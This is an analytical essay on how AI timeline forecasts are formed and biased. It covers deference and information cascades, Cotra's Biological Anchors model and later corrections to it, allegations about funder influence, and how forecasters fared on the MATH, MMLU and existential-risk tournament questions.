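By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were warning that their products could be catastrophic, and sceptics suspected that the warnings were a sales technique. Alexander (2026) describes several versions of this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. One is that warning that an AI could kill everyone makes it sound capable enough to run a customer's business. Another is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is that companies want rules that only large, well-connected firms can meet. If any of these were the main reason for the warnings, a company's claims about when powerful AI will arrive would deserve little trust.

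Alexander answers that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. He left so that he could speak freely, though, and a company would gain little from marketing that led its staff to resign. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

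Some employees were willing to lose a lot of money over their views, which people rarely do for a claim they don't believe. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed this could cost him about $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions.

The company leaders' records also count against the charge. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that competing AI developers would need to cooperate on safety. He can't have invented the worry to sell a product, because nobody had built one yet.

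Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that companies made up the danger of AI, but weaker against the milder claim that they choose which of their sincere beliefs to publicise, and when. The evidence also concerns the danger of advanced AI more than when it will arrive, and someone worried enough to give up a fortune could still be wrong about the date by twenty years.

### How copying can mislead a group

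*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a group of sensible people can settle on a wrong answer just by learning from one another, even without a financial motive or a fear of embarrassment. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt some behaviour, and each can see what earlier people did but not why.

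To apply the model to a forecast, suppose people say in turn whether AGI will arrive by 2040. They all start with even odds, and each has a private piece of evidence with a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer. The first person follows their evidence. If the second person's evidence agrees with the first person's answer, they give the same answer. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

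Suppose the first two people both say yes. The first answer doubles the odds of yes. The second multiplies them by only 5/4, because the coin might have decided it, so the odds are now 2.5 to 1. If the third person's own evidence points to no, it halves these odds to 5 to 4, which still favours yes. The third person therefore says yes whatever their evidence is. The fourth person learns nothing from that answer, so they face the same odds and do the same, as does everyone after them.

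The chance that this goes wrong is easy to work out:

- Right cascade: the first person is right (2/3), and the second gives the same answer, either from their own evidence or by the coin (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6). The chance is 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9.
- Wrong cascade: the first person is wrong (1/3), and the second gives the same answer (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3). The chance is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.
- No cascade yet: the first two disagree, which has the remaining chance of 2/9. The next pair then starts afresh.

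Therefore, 2 in 7 cascades, or about 29%, are wrong. One person acting alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a thousand people in a cascade are only slightly more accurate than one person. If 101 people had each voted using only their own evidence, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

A cascade is also fragile. Suppose that after a thousand people have said yes, someone publishes one piece of evidence for no, as strong as each person's private evidence. The odds of yes fall from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1, and the next person whose own evidence points to no will say no. Bikhchandani and his co-authors used this to explain why fashions that seem universal can collapse quickly. A sudden change in everyone's timelines, like the one in November 2026, could therefore come from a cascade breaking or starting, but it could also come from strong evidence.

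A complete cascade is less likely among real forecasters than in the model. Forecasters give dates, which carry more information than a yes or no. Someone who hears "2040" and answers "2046" reveals that their own evidence points later, and the next person can use that information. People also trust their own evidence more than the model assumes. In laboratory versions with forty players, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 runs, although the theory predicts one practically every time. The model fits all-or-nothing choices better, such as whether to take AGI seriously or change careers because of it.

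### How much a panel knows

Partial copying still reduces what a group of forecasters knows. Suppose there are n forecasters whose errors are all the same typical size, and let r be the correlation between any two of their errors. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all make the same mistake. Write s² for the variance of one forecaster's error, which measures its typical size squared. The variance of the average forecast's error is then

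s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With unrelated errors the variance would be s² ÷ n. Comparing the two shows that the panel is only as good as a smaller panel of independent forecasters, whose number is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 forecasters | Worth of 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
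| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is r, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/r independent forecasters. Even at a correlation of 0.2, a thousand forecasters are worth no more than five independent ones. Adding a few people with different training and friends would help more than adding thousands like those already on the panel.

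Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors about AI timelines are, because measuring those errors requires knowing when AGI arrives. The spread of forecasts doesn't reveal the correlation either, because it reflects only the part of the error that people don't share. If a shared mistake added twenty years to everyone's date, the dates could still be scattered over a century. The wide disagreement in AI Impacts' surveys therefore doesn't guarantee that the mistakes cancel out. Errors can also be correlated without copying, since people who never talk to each other but read the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes.

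### Whom people said they followed

Clarke suspected that most stated timelines could be traced to about ten people, and ran a survey to find out. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people often discuss AI risk. In October 2022, each respondent named the three people they deferred to most on timelines, in order, and could include themselves.

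Respondents most often named their own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had published a long forecast in 2020. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano (who had left OpenAI to found a research nonprofit) and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

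These few names represent even fewer separate opinions. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because all three based their views on similar assumptions and arguments. Some of the people named less often may also have taken their dates from those named more often. Few respondents relied much on Metaculus or AI Impacts' surveys, which combine forecasts from far more people.

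The survey supports part of Clarke's suspicion. A handful of forecasters had great influence on the respondents, so a mistake in Cotra's forecast could have spread to many others. Critics later alleged that a funder had influenced one well-known forecast of the period, and any resulting bias would have spread in the same way. But the survey was open to anyone, and its 91 volunteers may not resemble the other users of those forums, let alone AI researchers in general. The survey also had no question about how much weight respondents gave each forecaster, so its results don't distinguish someone who moved their date by one year from someone who copied a forecaster's date.

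The high number of people who named themselves is doubtful too, because having one's own view on timelines carries prestige on these forums and people may claim one even in an anonymous survey. One user admitted that they might have ticked that box even though their view was mostly confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from friends. Conversely, deferring to Cotra does not necessarily make someone part of a cascade. A reader who had studied her report and found it better than their own guess would give the same answer as someone who had only heard the date.

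### A danger that is always just ahead

In 2025 Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, claimed that AI danger always seems to be just ahead. Valentine suspected that people feel a catastrophe approaching for personal reasons, attach a date to the feeling, and choose another date when that one passes. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, internetofbugs argues more harshly that people who predict superintelligence soon move the date when they turn out wrong, and that no evidence could change their minds.

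If forecasters based their dates on a feeling, the time they predicted until advanced AI would stay about the same whatever AI systems did. Good's predictions seem to fit that pattern, but the Metaculus median does not, because it has moved decades closer. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later after publishing its *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, then earlier in 2026 as it measured faster progress in coding. Forecasters who revise their dates in both directions and cite the measurements behind the changes are responding to evidence, although they may still be responding to it badly.

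A median forecast that always stays the same number of years away would not prove the claim either, because someone who honestly gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year also keeps the median a fixed distance away. The probabilities forecasters gave for particular dates can distinguish that person from someone with a fixed sense of doom. The honest forecaster will have given AGI a 10% chance of arriving within the next year and will be wrong in about one year out of ten, while the other will keep calling arrival within the next year likely.

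### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations can produce the same date, but each should leave different traces.

| Explanation | Effect on stated dates | What one would expect to see if it is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of seeming alarmist | Later | The same person gives earlier dates in private than in public |
| Fear of another AI winter | Later | Researchers who lived through a winter give later dates than equally experienced people who didn't |
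| Funding and marketing | Earlier | People's dates move later when they stop profiting from AI |
| Selection into the field | Earlier | People who join already had early dates, and working there doesn't change them |
| Copying | Either | Dates cluster around those of a few people, and most followers can't explain them |
| A lasting sense of doom | Earlier | The time remaining stays the same whatever AI systems do |
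| Shared evidence | Either | Groups that rarely talk to each other move together after the same result |

Nobody has asked a large sample of researchers when they expect advanced AI, first in public and then in private, or followed people from before they joined an AI company until after they left. Kokotajlo kept forecasting early dates after leaving OpenAI, which counts against a financial motive in his case. But departures can also make the effect of selection harder to see. If the most worried employees are the most likely to resign, those who remain will look calmer than the people the companies originally attracted.

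Even a proven motive for stating a date would not show that the date is wrong. Suppose an executive who wants to raise money has a 90% chance of saying that AGI will arrive by 2035 if it will, and an 80% chance of saying so if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so a listener who began at 10% should move to about 11%. The statement is very weak evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 10%. If the same executive said that AGI would not arrive by 2035, that would be much stronger evidence, because they would have a 20% chance of saying so if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. It would halve the listener's odds that AGI will arrive by 2035, lowering the probability from 10% to about 5%.

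A person's reasons can also be good regardless of their motive for seeking them. A company that wants investors to believe in fast progress may publish accurate measurements of it. Taylor's critique should therefore be judged by what happened to AI after 2019, which counted against the sceptics. One participant in the original discussion who had doubted the enthusiasts wrote six years later that the enthusiasts, whatever their incentives, had been right to think people underrated AI.

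### Remedies

The most useful habit is to report an independent impression separately from an all-things-considered belief, as Clarke recommended. In the cascade model, the third person is right to follow the first two, but this harms later people, who never learn what the third person's evidence was. If everyone announced their evidence along with their answer, a long enough run of contrary evidence would overturn a mistaken majority. Forecasters can still defer to better-informed people when making decisions, provided they also say what they would have thought on their own.

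They can do this only if they form an impression before hearing everyone else's. Kahneman had his team write down their estimates privately for that reason. Grace suggested letting people discuss a worry in pairs or small groups before raising it with a large group, because it is easier to admit a doubt to one person than to fifty. Alexander proposed asking AI researchers which views they would feel uncomfortable stating, which would show more directly whether social pressure pushes stated timelines earlier or later.

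People with secret reasons for their timelines can still publish their probability distribution and say roughly how much of it depends on those reasons. A reader of Taylor's essay pointed out that doing this reveals almost nothing about how to build AGI. Others can then discount the part that depends on secret reasons as much as they like.

Forecasters can also write down in advance which results would change their minds, which makes those results harder to explain away if they happen. Yudkowsky's question about what AI will not do in the next two years works better as a written exercise than as a challenge to a panel. Another reader suggested asking researchers the question in surveys and following up later.

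## 2020 to 2022: the Biological Anchors forecast and its errors

Apart from relying on their own judgment, the people in Clarke's survey most often deferred to Ajeya Cotra, whose dates came from a model. She worked on it at Open Philanthropy from May 2019 to July 2020 and released it in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called Bio Anchors. The report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra defined this as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20–30% a year instead of 2–3%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. The Industrial Revolution sped up growth by a similar factor.

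Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck in AI. This let her split the problem into how much computation it would take to train an advanced AI system and when someone could afford that much.

### How much computation?

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Nobody knew how many FLOPs training a transformative system would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology.

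The simplest anchor was a human lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years, only three times as many as it took to train GPT-3. Cotra thought such low figures unlikely, because if they were right, someone could probably have trained a transformative system already. She also expected machines to learn less efficiently than people, so her median for this anchor was 10²⁸, ten thousand times the raw figure.

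Three more anchors start from the brain's size and assume that researchers train a network with the methods of 2020. Cotra assumed that the network would need 10¹⁶ operations for each second of thought, ten times her figure for the brain, and about 22 trillion training examples. The cost then depends on how long the system has to work on each example before it gets useful feedback, which she called the effective horizon. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback after about a second, but one that learns to run a research project might wait for months. With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, the total is

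10¹⁶ × 32 × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10³⁰

which is close to her median of 10³¹ for short horizons. Medium horizons run from about 17 minutes to 12 days, and long ones from 12 days to 32 years.

In the genome anchor, the network has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The evolution anchor is the total computation in all animal brains since neurons first appeared. More than 90% of that computation took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

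| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | After all expected improvements in methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ | 10% |

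The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

### When could someone afford it?

Cotra projected three trends. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until the improvements reached the limits in the table. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and eventually about 1% of US GDP. In 2021, 1% of US GDP was $233 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*.

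By 2050, a dollar would therefore buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and $233 billion would buy about 10³². That meets the median requirement of four of the six anchors, which have a combined weight of 65%. But each median in the table comes from a distribution spanning several orders of magnitude, so the model's probability by 2050 is lower, at 47%. Epoch AI puts the model's probability at 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. After considering other evidence, Cotra put her own median at about 2050.

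The model combines two kinds of evidence. Forecasters could measure past trends in prices, spending and algorithms, though extending them for thirty years takes judgment. No one could measure how much computation transformative AI needs, so Cotra relied on a theoretical argument that if evolution built a general intelligence with a certain amount of computation, engineers would need an amount within a few orders of magnitude of it.

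### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky criticized this argument in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power in different ways, and he thought the same was true of computation. He expected researchers to build AGI by some method that nobody yet knew, and the computation it required would have no fixed relation to the amount a brain uses. Moravec had also started from the brain's computing power in 1988, and the date he predicted had proved wrong.

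Yudkowsky declined to give his own date but said that 2050 was too late an estimate. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find better ones.

Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, accepted much of this but moved his own forecast a little towards Cotra's. He thought that computation had driven AI progress fairly reliably, and that human inventions usually come within a few orders of magnitude of nature's efficiency. The first assumption separates computation from watts, since AI systems had measurably improved when companies used more computation, but it does not show that the amount the brain uses is the right target.

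For that, the model needs the second assumption, which was supported by an eight-page comparison of natural and artificial devices. One of Cotra's defenders, a researcher who had worked at a lab funded by Open Philanthropy, admitted that this support was "very small and fragile" in a reply to a later post by Yudkowsky. He wanted more examples and a check on whether the gap between nature and engineering had been similar in 1950 or 2000. He still thought Bio Anchors, though flawed, was better than any other way to forecast AI.

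Kokotajlo defended the framework but not the anchors. He compared the framework to a climate model, which anyone can run with their own inputs. For example, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and enter a different rate of improvement. When he put his own estimates into Cotra's spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2030.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of about three for everything she had learned and reconsidered in those two years.

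Her four most important reasons were reconsidered arguments:

- She had assumed that a transformative system must do almost everything a remote scientist can do. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research. If that made the field ten times faster, ten years of further work would take one.
- Such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. That ability had been her main reason for expecting long horizons.
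- She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.
- She had extended trends in hardware and algorithms as if nothing affected them. In reality, profitable AI would attract more investment in research, and early systems would do some of the research themselves.

Observed results did less to change Cotra's forecast. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already given that an 80% chance. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. She also corrected her starting point, because a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. At the growth rate in her model, that difference was equivalent to a little under two years.

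Cotra also had two reasons to move her date later. Companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she had expected, and researchers at DeepMind had shown that large models should be trained on more data than her formula allowed for. One reader found the second update perverse, because companies could use the DeepMind result to get better models for the same money. The result made Cotra's date later only because she had fixed the size of the network by comparing it with a brain. This illustrates what Yudkowsky disliked about the method.

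Cotra acknowledged social pressures in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to move slowly. But most of her friends already expected advanced AI soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although most economists and AI researchers would have considered them too early. She suspected that the revision might have put her near the median of the people she spent most time with. She thanked several of them for the arguments that had changed her mind, so the revision could reflect good arguments, her friends' influence, or both.

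### What the model got wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) used a comparison by John Crox. Crox had checked the inputs to Cotra's model and to Davidson's 2023 successor model against figures from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest training run | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
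| Both combined | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra was roughly right about spending and hardware prices, but she didn't account for companies training their models for longer, and she badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it is 10.7-fold. The wait is longer in her model because growth slows once spending reaches its ceiling.

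Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a system that nobody has built. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

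Davidson's model, which allowed AI to speed up AI research, had a median of 2043. When Crox ran it with Epoch AI's figures, the median moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the basic approach was sound, since correcting two inputs produces a date in line with other current forecasts. But matching other forecasts doesn't show that the date is right, and although growth in computation can now be checked, the amount that transformative AI needs still can't. Replying to Yudkowsky (2025) in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's milestone requires economic growth of 20–30% a year. He thought 2050 was still a reasonable median for that, and gave 2045 as his own.

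Alexander also found that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes chances of the Second Coming and of gifts from aliens. Even if these cancelled out, a minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. The criticism of the method is fair, but a strange estimate at one end does not make the middle one wrong.

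The two essays also disagree about whether the new method Yudkowsky predicted has arrived. Since 2024, companies have improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering. By one estimate, training GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much computation as training GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. The reply to Alexander counts this shift as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander considers it too small to count, and thinks AI came sooner mainly because existing methods produced results quickly. On either view, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was probably too late, but he did not predict that the main reason would be faster progress within deep learning.

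The model was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had noticed one cause by 2022. Cotra used a wide distribution for the computation required but single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Using distributions for those rates too would have put more probability on both early and late dates.

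### Did the funder keep the dates late?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky argued that the problem went beyond one mistaken input. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had held badly mistaken views about AI, that funding had depended on these views, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them over better ones. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's report was typical of the views that would determine whether MIRI, which he co-founded, got money. He claimed that sincere people had failed to stop their beliefs from drifting towards "what plays well with our funders and friends".

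He asked for evidence against this, and several people offered some. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had asked colleagues there for their timelines in 2017, without letting them see one another's answers. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. At least for that institute, this is strong evidence against the charge that people at Oxford generally expected AI late. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy had earlier timelines than Cotra's.

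The defender from the funded lab agreed that Open Philanthropy's view in 2020 amounted to a median arrival date about thirty years away. But he said its staff had worried about influencing the people they funded, and one had refused to tell him their opinion for that reason. Others in the discussion said much of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work that would matter most if AI came early. Such grants would limit the practical effect of a late median, though nobody gave a full accounting.

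An engineer who worked on Davidson's 2023 model said that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT, released two months before the report, prompted the work by making early dates respectable. Open Philanthropy had also published Davidson's earlier report, which put the chance of AGI by 2100 at only 20%, so the foundation was not enforcing a single date.

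Yudkowsky also said that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, all the prize money went to arguments for later dates or lower risk. He thought the foundation might also have signalled to superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, that it wanted disagreement in that direction. But this would not easily explain how far the superforecasters were from the foundation's view. In 2022 they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 also gave later dates than hers, although for a different milestone. People with no connection to Open Philanthropy made the same mistake, often to a greater degree, so the funder's influence is not needed to explain it.

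One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that others would hear that AI was important without hearing that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, publicly stated dates were later than some that insiders considered plausible, for reasons unrelated to pleasing a funder.

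### How much room the model left

A model with this many inputs can produce almost any date. In Cotra's model, raising the compute requirement tenfold delays the result by nearly two years while spending is growing quickly, and by four years or more once spending reaches its ceiling. Cotra also had to use judgment to weight the anchors, discount low estimates and define transformative AI. Kokotajlo got 2030 and Cotra got about 2050 from the same spreadsheet. Yudkowsky asked why people who could get either answer did not just admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

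A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* described how this could happen without dishonesty. An institution can commission a long report with equations and graphs, and happen to choose an author who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock anyone. The author might look harder for mistakes when a result seems absurdly early than when it seems respectable. Such uneven scrutiny could matter in a step like Cotra's discount on low estimates, though her stated reason for it had nothing to do with respectability. Her 2022 revision also shows that she had other ways to reach an earlier date, since a higher measured rate of algorithmic progress was not among its main reasons.

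Social influence could have contributed less to the largest error, however. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to 1.7-fold growth a year. Cotra assumed slower growth, but that choice accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between her combined growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and Epoch AI's 10.7-fold, measured on a logarithmic scale. About half comes from the difference between Hernandez and Brown's result and Epoch AI's later figure for the same trend, and the rest comes from computing power. If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's number unchanged, her combined growth rate would still have been less than half of Epoch AI's.

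## 2021 to 2023: how benchmark results and chatbots changed minds

Researchers can check a forecast of how well AI will do on a particular test within a year or two, but nobody can score Cotra's forecast until transformative AI arrives. Researchers collected several sets of these test forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and most forecasters underestimated language models. In the same years, chatbots let millions of people see for themselves what the models could do.

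### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest to forecast the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. One of the tests, MATH, which his group had made, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other two involved recognising actions in videos, and recognising objects in pictures subtly altered to fool the system.

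Steinhardt found 60 to 70 forecasters through Hypermind, a website that pays people according to the accuracy of their probabilities. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, and Steinhardt's group had found that scores rose only slowly as models grew. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% for the 2025 score. Steinhardt was surprised they expected such fast progress. If the trend they predicted continued, a system would score 80% by about 2028, which he said seemed "wild".

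On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. It scored 50.3% on MATH.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Objects in altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four results were independent, well-judged 90% intervals would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. But the two misses were probably related, since both tests measure language models. If Google had made its announcement a day later, the 2022 forecast for MATH would have looked much better, but the forecast of 21% for 2023 would still have been far too low.

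Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that without the limit his interval might have included the MMLU result, but probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score in 2026 would be above the one Minerva reached in 2022. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had no recorded forecasts from them.

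In 2021 researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, so there was hardly a trend to extend. One of Steinhardt's readers suggested that a better starting point was how quickly scores had risen on other tests soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew of such cases would have given a higher probability to a sudden jump on MATH.

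In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He listed improvements he thought researchers might make, such as using larger models or getting models to write out better intermediate steps, and estimated how many points each would add. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that this worked well. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above it. He had overlooked that larger models usually also train on more data. Hypermind's forecasters again forecast far too low a score on MMLU, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already beat their median.

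The scores kept rising. Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021) resolved at 94.8%, while Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52% by mid-2025.

Forecasters also sometimes overestimated AI progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. In Steinhardt's contest, AI did worse than expected on the altered pictures. The big surprises were about language models, so they were strong evidence of an early AGI only for people who thought language models were the way to build it.

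### The persuasion tournament

Steinhardt's forecasters mostly worked alone, but the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They forecast threats to humanity up to 2100 and many nearer events.

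Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast in private, then discussed their forecasts in teams, with superforecasters and experts kept apart. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation, and the organisers gave cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates voted most useful.

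The organisers could eventually pay people for accurate forecasts of the next few years, but not for forecasts of 2100. For questions about dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. In theory, if everyone expects the others to think carefully, each person's best guess at the others' answers is their own careful answer. But the method also rewards knowing what colleagues believe. Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts, and that high scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members had often discussed forecasts with each other. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that they were right about 2100.

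In the private stage, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The experts' median had moved closer to the superforecasters' but was still about eight times as high. Karger thought news during those months might explain some of the change.

The groups disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive. For a milestone defined by a long list of abilities, the experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. Their dispute about danger was also partly about dates. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 when told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

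Participants could not settle some arguments because they disagreed about whose opinions to defer to. Karger recalled experts who based their estimates on a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who answered that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

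But people can reason well and still disagree. Two people who start with different probabilities have no reason to change them after hearing arguments they both already knew. The two sides also made similar forecasts for the next few years because, as Karger put it, the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. Events in that period could therefore do little to settle their dispute.

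### Who was more accurate?

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Four of the questions were about AI tests, including QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians from around the world. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

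| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. A year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems got perfect scores.

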